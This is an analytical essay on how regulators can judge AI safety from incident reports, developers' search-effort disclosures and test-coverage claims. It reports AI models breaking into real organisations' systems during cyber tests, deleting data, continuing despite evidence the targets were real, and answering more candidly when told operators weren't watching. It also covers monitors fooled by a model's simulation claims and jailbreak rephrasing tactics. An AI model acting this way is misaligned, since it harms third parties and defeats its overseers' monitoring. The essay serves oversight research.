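A more basic problem is that some AI failures don't show up in any single case. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single doctor can tell, because any one patient with an 80% chance may not have the disease. Only someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group will notice. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers give quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, with checks for unstable results.

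*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found incident reports for only 36 of 691 AI-enabled devices. The other 655 could be safe, rarely used, or used by doctors who ignore bad results without reporting them. Outside the US, the reports can be hard to find. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, looked at 20 regulatory databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. To find AI incidents, they had to start with products they already knew and then search similar product codes. An AI regulator could avoid this by including a field for the model and its version from the start.

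### Crashes and disengagements

Car regulators have tried counting both crashes and more frequent events. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and the more common driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This avoids a dispute over whether the car or the driver was in control at the last moment.

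Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA has amended the order several times. In June 2025 it extended the deadline to five days, stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance, and set a $1,000 property damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also make counts from before and after the amendment less comparable. If reports fell in late 2025, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop came from safer cars.

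The crash reports have the same weaknesses as drug reports. The data collected under the order don't include miles driven, and two companies may report the same crash. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it data after a crash will also learn about many more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so its cars could have more reported crashes than a rival's even if they were safer.

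California tried to measure the safety of self-driving cars without waiting for crashes. Its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing the cars to report their "disengagements" and miles driven every year, so anyone could calculate a rate. A disengagement meant that the technology failed and switched off, or that the test driver had to take over for safety. Disengagements were an appealing measure because they happen often, while Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show anything about deaths.

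People used these rates to rank companies, but critics, including some of the companies, objected that the rates weren't comparable. One company might test on quiet suburban roads and another in the centre of San Francisco. The denominator was fine, but companies weren't counting the same kind of event, partly because drivers had to judge whether taking over was necessary. A company that told drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, so the measure could reward the more dangerous policy.

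In April 2025, the department proposed replacing these annual reports with reports on miles driven, stranded vehicles, hard braking and system failures that affect driving. Hard braking is a better measure in one respect, because the car can record it without relying on the driver's judgment. But it still depends on traffic, and a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian would record no hard braking.

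The number of times people override an agent would be an unreliable measure for an AI regulator. A company with careful supervisors would report more overrides, and its count would fall if the supervisors stopped paying attention.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry*, published in September 2026, is the closest equivalent to these databases for AI agents. Its main set contains 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself. In 81 of these (24%), someone suffered real harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was hurt.

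It would be easy to read the 24% as the chance that an agent failure causes harm. The full catalogue of 487 records shows why this is a mistake:

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

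Whether a record involves harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public. If researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities next month, the share of harmful records would fall sharply, even though agents would be no safer. The share also depends heavily on a few prolific sources, and excluding the ten largest raises it from 24% to 40% in the main population.

The same problem affects the comparison between assistants and fully autonomous agents. In the main population, real harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. This gap is misleading because most records about assistants are disclosed vulnerabilities, which almost never involve harm. When the compilers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still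 be dangerous, but regulators can't establish that from these records.

The people who compiled the registry work for Anaconda, which sells security products for AI agents. They acknowledge this conflict of interest, which could have affected which events they collected and how they labelled them. One person made or settled the original labels. A second person checked every record but could see those labels, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree on a label.

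The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Every one of the 1,054 security test cases for agents in InjecAgent involves an attacker who plants malicious instructions. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, and they include cases where agents ran destructive commands on their own. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database, which a coding agent on Replit reportedly did in July 2025. A regulator can ask a developer whether it tests for such failures without knowing how common they are.

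### Two designs for general-purpose AI

Two papers from 2025 propose how the US could collect reports about general-purpose AI. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford, reviews 11 existing reporting systems and recommends one approach. Wei and Heim studied nine industries and mostly describe when each choice works. Both papers would require companies to report severe harm and let other people report voluntarily, but they differ on much of the rest.

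Gailmard and colleagues would require the main AI developers, who know most about their models, to report incidents. Users and companies that build products on those models could report voluntarily. Reports would be collected centrally, then sent to the agency that covers the product, such as the FDA for medical devices. Wei and Heim lean more towards several systems for different groups, because knowledge of AI incidents is spread across many companies and users. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of staff. But having several systems can lead to duplication, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them and some are duplicates.

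The drug-advice example supports a broader duty than the one Gailmard and colleagues propose. If a pharmacy chain builds its chatbot on someone else's model, the chain will hear about the bleeding patient long before the developer does. A duty that covers only the developer would miss the case unless the chain chose to report it.

It is harder to decide which events should trigger a report. Gailmard and colleagues would begin with a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm the agency. Wei and Heim put more weight on near misses because serious harm is so rare. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, so a regulator that collected only the severe cases would have had very little to learn from.

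Any reporting trigger also has to be precise. Wei and Heim describe how some US states once excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies didn't report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. An AI rule that excused companies from reporting incidents "during testing" could easily create a similar gap, given how much harm OpenAI's agents did during a test.

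The sharpest disagreement is about confidentiality and punishment. Gailmard and colleagues want a safe harbour that would protect companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and haven't been wilfully negligent. They would also allow anonymous or confidential reports and publish anonymised data. They draw partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator mostly can't use the reports against them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

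Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation reporting system would work for AI. When the US railway regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Anonymous reports are also difficult to follow up. More fundamentally, Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people won't report their mistakes to an agency that might fine them. They suggest separate systems if a government wants both.

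A safe harbour for incident reports seems right for individual employees, who could report near misses to a body that can't punish anyone. But if a developer could escape a penalty by reporting a death it should have prevented, the safe harbour would protect the behaviour that the regulator most wants to deter. A narrower version, covering near misses but not serious harm, would keep most of the benefit.

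Both systems would still produce incident counts, not rates. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators need statistics on how much people use each model, and for what, to judge the size of a risk.

### Decisions that incident reports can support

Incident reports are most useful when they reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership between academic researchers and regulators, started in 1998, that investigated individual drug cases in detail. It found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and its work led to new warnings on labels. The reports would have achieved little without that investigation.

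A few well-documented reports are also enough to open an inquiry. In the case of the bleeding patients, an official would know from the reports where to look. The official could have testers put the same question to the chatbot and ask the company for its conversation logs, which can provide the failure rate missing from the reports.

The reports can sometimes justify more than an inquiry. If investigators confirm that the chatbot's advice put 30 people in hospital in one month, the official knows that it harmed at least that many, which could be enough for an order to block the advice.

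Incident reports alone can't show which of two products is safer. If a rival chatbot has only three confirmed cases, it may be safer, or it may have a tenth of the users, or its users may not know where to complain. To rank the two, the official would need usage figures for both and some reason to believe that people report failures of each equally often. Testing both chatbots with the same questions would be much easier than getting that information.

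An absence of reports also does not show that a chatbot is safe. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions, which amounts to 30 a month, and users report 1 in 100 of these answers. The regulator would have a 74% chance of receiving no reports that month. Over six months, the chatbot would give around 180 dangerous answers, and the regulator would still have about a 16% chance of receiving no reports.

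## Disclosures of how hard the developer searched

A regulator that has received no incident reports about a chatbot can ask the company whether it has looked for dangerous answers itself. The company could truthfully reply "we searched and found nothing" after either a brief search or a thorough one. If one employee tried 30 questions in an afternoon, the regulator learns almost nothing from that reply. If five pharmacists searched for a month, and had first shown that they could get dangerous answers out of a model known to give them, the regulator has a decent reason to worry less.

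A search-effort disclosure lets the official tell the two searches apart. It should state:

- who searched, and what they know about the subject
- how many hours they spent
- how many attempts they made, and what they counted as one attempt
- how much computing they used, which matters most when AI agents do the searching
- which version of the model they had, and whether they could see its written reasoning or its weights
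- whether filters and other safeguards were on or off
- which methods they used, including how they screened the results
- why they stopped

Some of these items change what a result means. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model does by itself, so the failures testers find might never reach a customer. If they find no failures with the safeguards on, that may only mean that nobody has yet found a way around the filter. The reason for stopping matters because a team that ran out of money while still finding new failures has probably missed more than a team that had found nothing new for two weeks.

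METR (2026) briefly discloses how it searched in its June summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. METR accessed the model through a programming interface, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and received a little further information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but added that the 38 tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. An official can see from this disclosure that the judgment depends partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told METR.

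### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of a search, including what went wrong with it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems.

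According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off, as is usual in such tests.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, copying user data and deleting an account. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, and then got into a security company's database. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

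Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, although the earliest of these runs was in April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

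The July search also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had many transcripts to search and wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The model tried to give up on its task eight times during the run, but the command for doing so didn't work.

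An official can't detect this kind of mistake from a large number such as 141,006. The search never reached the January run, so the agents had no chance to assess it. The official should therefore ask how the developer decided which transcripts to search and how it checked that none were missing.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) describes a much wider scan that Anthropic ran next. The scan covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

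The incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts scanned, or about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts presumably came from tasks that gave the model no reason to attack anyone. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking task with internet access deliberately enabled, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

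### Finding four known cases out of four

The wider scan found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This is some evidence that the scan works, but four cases are very few. If the scan catches a share *s* of such incidents, its chance of catching all four is *s*⁴. When *s* is 47%, that chance is 5%:

*s*⁴ = 0.05, so *s* = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that the scan catches at least about 47% of incidents like these. The calculation is the same as for the upper confidence bound in a test with no failures, with missed incidents counted as failures.

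Even 47% is probably too high. Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, and the filter looked for signs of internet access, which all four had. All four also happened in tests that the same firm built with the same misconfiguration. If the incidents are so alike that any scan would catch all four or none, they count as a single trial, and the bound falls to 5%.

The scan still helps an official estimate how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. If it catches only 47% of incidents, and the transcripts contained five more of the same kind, it would have had only a 4% chance of missing all five. On that assumption, an official could be fairly confident that Anthropic has no more than about four undiscovered incidents of this kind. That confidence wouldn't extend to other kinds of incidents. For example, if a model had damaged Anthropic's own systems without leaving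 any sign of internet access, the filter would have dropped the transcript before Claude reviewed it.

To find out how often the scan misses incidents, Anthropic would do better to test it on more cases known to be bad than to have people reread a sample of the rejected transcripts. Incidents are so rare that a sample wouldn't help much. If people reread 300 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed and found nothing, up to 1% of the 9.2 million, or about 90,000, could still contain an incident.

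### The withdrawn explanation

A developer that stops searching too early can find an incident but get its cause wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been wrong about where they were, arguably with good reason, because their instructions said they had no internet access. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

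By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments. During its run, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. In the run itself, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

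Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the new evidence. It abandoned its original plan in every replay only when the evidence was unambiguous, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

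Replays also made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had originally backed away, it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the original outcome may have been lucky. A regulator relying on the July report would have taken a single run as a sign that newer models behave better.

Investigators also have difficulty questioning a model because its answers depend on who appears to be reading them. When Mythos 5 was asked normally, 13% of its answers included an admission that it might be causing real harm. The rate was 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators wouldn't see.

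The change of explanation would also change what a regulator ordered. The July explanation suggests that developers should check their network connections and state clearly which systems a model may touch, and the September one suggests that they should also change how they train models. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it thinks Mythos 5's training should have included exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only if it accepted that. Anthropic had left these exercises out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy.

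Outsiders can check part of this account. Anthropic has released a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run, though in July it said it couldn't yet publish the others without exposing the affected organisations. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

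METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI was unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR has since published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's August risk report rather than these incidents. The reviewers disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication.

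### Replications in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how prone a model is to this behaviour, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the tests. In one, the model could solve the task only by going outside the limits it had been given. An AI auditor ran the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

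The difference between Mythos 5 and the later models is far too large to be chance. It is less clear that Anthropic's models are steadily improving, because Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, took a severely harmful action in 22% of the simulated runs, less often than either later model.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary use. The auditor was trying to make the models misbehave, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders and couldn't check all their decisions by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

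Whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the simulation, it had first concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The UK institute's researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. For a regulator, their view seems safer than a developer's argument that the behaviour is harmless because the situation was fake, since Mythos 5 also claimed its situation was fake when it was on the real internet.

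### Positive controls

A positive control is a case known to contain the failure, which testers use to check that their search would find it. Medical laboratories do the same when they test a sample from a patient known to have the disease alongside the new samples. If the known sample comes back negative, the laboratory can't trust its other negative results that day.

One of Anthropic's simulations recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack. As a positive control, Anthropic also tested a model that it had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. This was a good control because it showed that the simulation was not too crude to elicit an attack from any model. A model with the same tendency would have less than a 1% chance of getting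 through ten runs without attacking.

But the control was an extreme case, so a model with a much weaker tendency could still have passed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also points out that if the model under test realizes it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the search will catch it less often than it catches the control.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on real incidents as positive controls, with mixed results. One monitor reviews transcripts after the event, including the model's written reasoning, and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It caught the Opus 4.7 incident but flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions.

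However, removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had written down that it was causing harm. Running the monitor only with the reasoning, or only without it, would miss one of the two incidents, so a developer should probably do both. Anthropic would not have known this if it had tested the monitor on only one of them.

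Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a monitor's warnings. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training exercises, but reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. A search-effort disclosure should therefore include how many warnings reviewers dismissed, and positive controls should go through human review as well as automated monitoring.

### Telling unsafe models from safe ones

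A search that catches every known case can still be useless if it also flags too much harmless activity. Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But they also block so much legitimate security testing that Anthropic doesn't use them in its cybersecurity tests, so a warning from such a filter is weak evidence that a model has exceeded its instructions.

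Red-teaming is when people try to make a model fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that officials need to know how often the method produces a failure in an unsafe model and how often it does so in an acceptable one. The paper illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose a red team can break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable model 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a new model, that result had a 10% chance if the model is unsafe and a 90% chance if it is acceptable, so it multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Suppose a second team can also break an unsafe model 90% of the time, but can break an acceptable one 85% of the time. A failed attempt by this team had a 10% chance if the model is unsafe and a 15% chance if it is acceptable, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Five failed attempts in a row would multiply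 them by 7.6, which is less than a single failed attempt by the first team.

Both teams could advertise that they break 90% of unsafe models. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how often each team breaks a model the regulator already considers acceptable. This rate is harder to measure because someone first has to decide which model is acceptable. If people can't agree on one, the paper suggests using the highest plausible rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence from the search is.

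Officials also need to know what the team counts as an attempt. A skilled tester reads each answer and uses it to choose the next question, so the questions aren't independent. If the tester never thinks to ask about children's doses, none of the hundred questions will cover them. The paper therefore counts the whole adaptive campaign as one trial.

If a model answers a hundred independent questions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. A single unsuccessful campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign would succeed, which rules out almost nothing. To get a second trial, the developer needs another tester to start from the beginning without seeing the first tester's notes.

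### Estimating what nobody has found

A regulator can also compare the results of independent searches to estimate how many failures all of them missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose two teams search the drug-advice chatbot separately. The first finds 30 types of failure and the second finds 24, with 12 types in common. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the types that exist, and that came to 24, there must be about 60 in total:

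30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together, the teams have found 42 different types (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from the low 40s to about 75.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every type is equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always false. Suppose a chatbot has 100 types of failure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious types and a 10% chance of finding each of the 80 obscure ones. Each team will find about 26 types, 17 of them in common, and the formula will give a total of about 40. The estimate is too low because the teams find many of the same easy failures, so officials should usually treat it as a minimum.

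The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, so that one covers prescription drugs and the other covers herbal remedies, they will find almost none of the same failures, and the formula will greatly overestimate how many remain undiscovered.

The formula can mislead when searches aren't independent, as Anthropic's two searches show. The first found three incidents, and the second found four, including the same three. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remain to be found. But Anthropic designed the second search after studying the results of the first, so the overlap was almost guaranteed.

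Good-Turing estimation requires only one team. It is named after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who developed it from their wartime codebreaking. Suppose testers ask the chatbot 20,000 questions and sort the dangerous answers into types, and six of these types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next question will reveal a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of questions:

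6 / 20,000 = 0.03%

This works because any of the 20,000 questions could have been the last one the testers asked. The last question would have revealed a new type of failure only if no other question had revealed it, which is true of six questions. If users ask 100,000 similar questions a day, about 30 of the answers each day will be dangerous in a way that the testers never saw. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous those answers will be.

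Marcel Böhme brought this method to software testing in *STADS* (2018). Testers often use fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. Böhme compared this to a biologist surveying a forest for new species. Testers can defend a decision to stop because they can set in advance how small the estimated chance of another discovery has to be.

But many modern fuzzers are adaptive, meaning that they keep the inputs that reached a new part of the software and build further inputs from them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed that the ordinary estimates are then much too low, so testers who trust them could stop far too early. The estimates assume that the chance of finding a given error stays the same, but in an adaptive search it rises as the search goes on.

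Human red teams have a similar problem. A tester who gets one dangerous answer will often try twenty variations of the same question. The log then contains many repeats and few failure types that appear only once, so the estimate falls even though the tester has explored very little.

A developer can reduce this problem by counting campaigns instead of questions. Suppose ten testers run separate campaigns, and eight types of failure each turn up in only one campaign. Dividing eight by ten suggests that an eleventh campaign would find about 0.8 new types. If the figure were 0.1, a regulator could reasonably accept that more searching of the same kind would find little, though a different kind of search might still find many new types.

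### The penalty for looking harder

A developer that searches carefully will find more failures and may look less safe as a result. Anthropic could easily have avoided reporting its incidents by not looking for them, since the organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. It urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. They may well find problems too, because Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results from other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

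Current rules add to the problem. The EU code's reporting deadlines never start for a developer that doesn't look for failures, and records of a search can help a regulator prove what the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to search, or to keep few records if it does.

One remedy is to require every developer to search for failures. After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, according to The Decoder. If all developers have to do this, a careful developer no longer suffers for being the only one that looks. But companies may do only the required minimum. Rules that specify hours or staff numbers are especially easy to satisfy without finding anything, because a company can assign staff who don't know what to look for.

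Measuring how well a search works would be better than measuring how long it took. A regulator or outside auditor could plant known failures among a developer's transcripts, without telling the people who run the search, and see how many they find. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 20 types of failure. The first company reports 16 and finds eight of ten planted failures, while the second reports two and finds one of ten. The second looks much safer if the regulator compares only the reported counts. Dividing each count by the share of planted failures found corrects for the difference and gives 20 for both companies (16 ÷ 0.8 and 2 ÷ 0.1).

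Ten planted failures would give only a rough correction, particularly for the second company. To show with 95% confidence that a search catches at least 90% of such cases, a developer would have to plant 29 and find them all. That is a small number for a company that can scan 481 million transcripts. Making the planted cases realistic and varied enough is harder, since a search may catch last year's failures but miss new ones. Other developers can already test their monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic published, but it is only one case, and they could tune their monitors to catch it.

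A regulator could also be more lenient about failures that a company finds and reports itself than about failures that outsiders find. A safe harbour for near misses would partly achieve this. Outside assessors working inside a company would also help, provided they can search on their own initiative and the company can't stop them when they start finding failures.

None of this would protect a company that chose not to search. To penalise such a company, the law would have to make an adequate search a duty in itself. If an outsider then found a failure that the search should have caught, the regulator could penalise the company for not searching, without proving that anyone there knew about the failure.

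## Claims about what the tests covered

To judge whether a search should have caught a failure, an official needs to know what the search was supposed to cover. Developers usually describe this with a coverage claim, like the drug-advice company's statement that it tested 40 of 50 identified uses. The official should ask what the 50 uses are and who wrote the list, because the 80% coverage figure depends on what the list includes. The company could claim 100% by removing the ten untested uses from the list, without running another test.

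### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage claims about AI models mostly concern hazards, situations of use, combinations of inputs, or live traffic.

| Kind of coverage | Denominator | Who draws it up | What the chatbot company might claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A list of ways the model could do harm | The authors of a law or code for a few hazards, the developer for the rest | "We assessed all four risks named in the EU code" |
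| Situations of use | A list of users, purposes and settings | The developer | "We tested 40 of 50 identified uses" |
| Input combinations | Every combination of certain factors, such as age and language | The testers, who choose the factors and their values | "We tested every pair of values" |
| Live traffic | Everything the model is asked over some period | The company, which decides what traffic to count | "Our monitor reads 25% of conversations" |

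All four claims could be true of a chatbot that approves fatal combinations of medicines. None of the EU code's four compulsory risks concerns medical advice, and the tests behind the other three claims could all have left out questions about combining medicines.

A count of uses is also hard to interpret without knowing how common each use is. The 40 tested uses might account for 99% of the questions people ask or for 30%. Suppose they account for a share *c*, and the tests put an upper bound *u* on the failure rate within them. The tests provide no information about the other uses, where the chatbot could in principle fail every time. The highest overall failure rate compatible with the tests is therefore:

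*c* × *u* + (1 − *c*)

If the tested uses make up 90% of questions, and the chatbot answered 10,000 test questions without a failure, *u* is 0.03% and the overall bound is about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the untested uses, so asking another 100,000 questions about the tested uses would hardly lower the bound.

It is implausible that the chatbot would fail on every question from the untested uses. But if it received 100,000 questions a day, 10,000 of them from untested uses, a 5% failure rate on those 10,000 would produce 500 dangerous answers a day, compared with at most 27 from the tested uses. The company would do better to spend its next month testing the ten untested uses.

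### Combinations of inputs

Some failures occur only when several conditions are combined. The chatbot might correctly handle questions about a painkiller and questions from elderly patients, but wrongly approve the painkiller for an elderly patient with kidney disease. To look for such cases, testers choose the factors that might matter and a few values for each. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

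Testers often aim to cover every pair of values instead. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720 pairs of values. Each question uses one value of every factor, so it covers 45 of the 720.

Testers can cover every pair of values with 28 questions. They can arrange 16 questions so that any two of five factors show all 16 pairs of values, then have each of the other five factors copy the values of a different one of the first five. This misses only the pairs in which a factor and the one it copies have different values, and 12 more questions cover those. The company could then truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after testing less than 0.003% of the combinations.

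The painkiller failure depends on three factors: the drug, the patient's age and the state of the kidneys. There are 7,680 possible triples of factor values, and each question covers 120 of them, so 28 questions can cover at most 44%. Even a test that covers every pair of values is therefore more likely than not to miss a given triple.

Pairwise testing has a good record in conventional software. Researchers at NIST who studied software failures in the early 2000s found that most involved only one or two factors, and none involved more than six. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, which conventional programs normally don't do. If the chatbot approves the painkiller once in every 50 attempts, testers who ask once have a 98% chance of missing the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, they would need to ask 149 times. Doing that for all 28 questions takes 4,172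 attempts, which is still a small test for a chatbot.

The testers also have to think of the right factors, and wording is especially hard to divide into four values. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by writing a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role play. It recommends that developers report how consistently the model behaves across rephrasings, and how much better new kinds of attack work than familiar ones. Both figures would help an official judge whether one tested question can represent a hundred similar ones.

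### Why aircraft and cars have clearer denominators

Developers of aviation software can measure test coverage against the program's own code. Under DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept, developers of software whose failure could be catastrophic must show that their tests ran every statement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

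Suppose a warning sounds if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, or if the pilot presses a test button. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

- gear up, aircraft low, button not pressed: the warning sounds
- gear down, aircraft low, button not pressed: silence
- gear up, aircraft high, button not pressed: silence
- gear up, aircraft high, button pressed: the warning sounds

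For each condition, two of these tests give different results because of that condition. If some code never runs during testing, either a test is missing or the code has no documented purpose, and the developer has to find out which. Full coverage can't reveal that a safety check is missing from the code, so the standard also requires tests based on what the software is supposed to do.

This method works poorly for AI models. A model's code is mostly a fairly short set of arithmetic operations on billions of learned numbers, and typing "hello" runs nearly all of it. Testers could instead record which of the model's artificial neurons become active, but nobody has an agreed list of which ones should be active when a model gives safe medical advice.

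Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to drive. A company might choose motorways, speeds below 60 km/h, daylight and no snow. The company writes this list itself, but the car can help enforce it by handing control back to the driver or stopping when snow begins. An official can then ask for tests in every listed condition. Those tests can still miss unexpected events within the domain, such as a mattress lying in the road.

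The chatbot company could do something similar by restricting its product to 2,000 medicines and blocking questions about any others. That leaves 1,999,000 pairs of medicines. At 100,000 questions a day, the chatbot could answer one question about each pair in 20 days. Doses, patients and wording would still vary, but the company and the official would at least have a complete list of pairs to discuss.

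A developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because it sells the model for tasks that neither it nor its customers have thought of yet. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but there is no agreed way to sort the rest into groups in which one test represents all the others. A tester can read a conventional program's code to see whether it treats patients aged 66 and 67 identically, but has to test a model on both ages.

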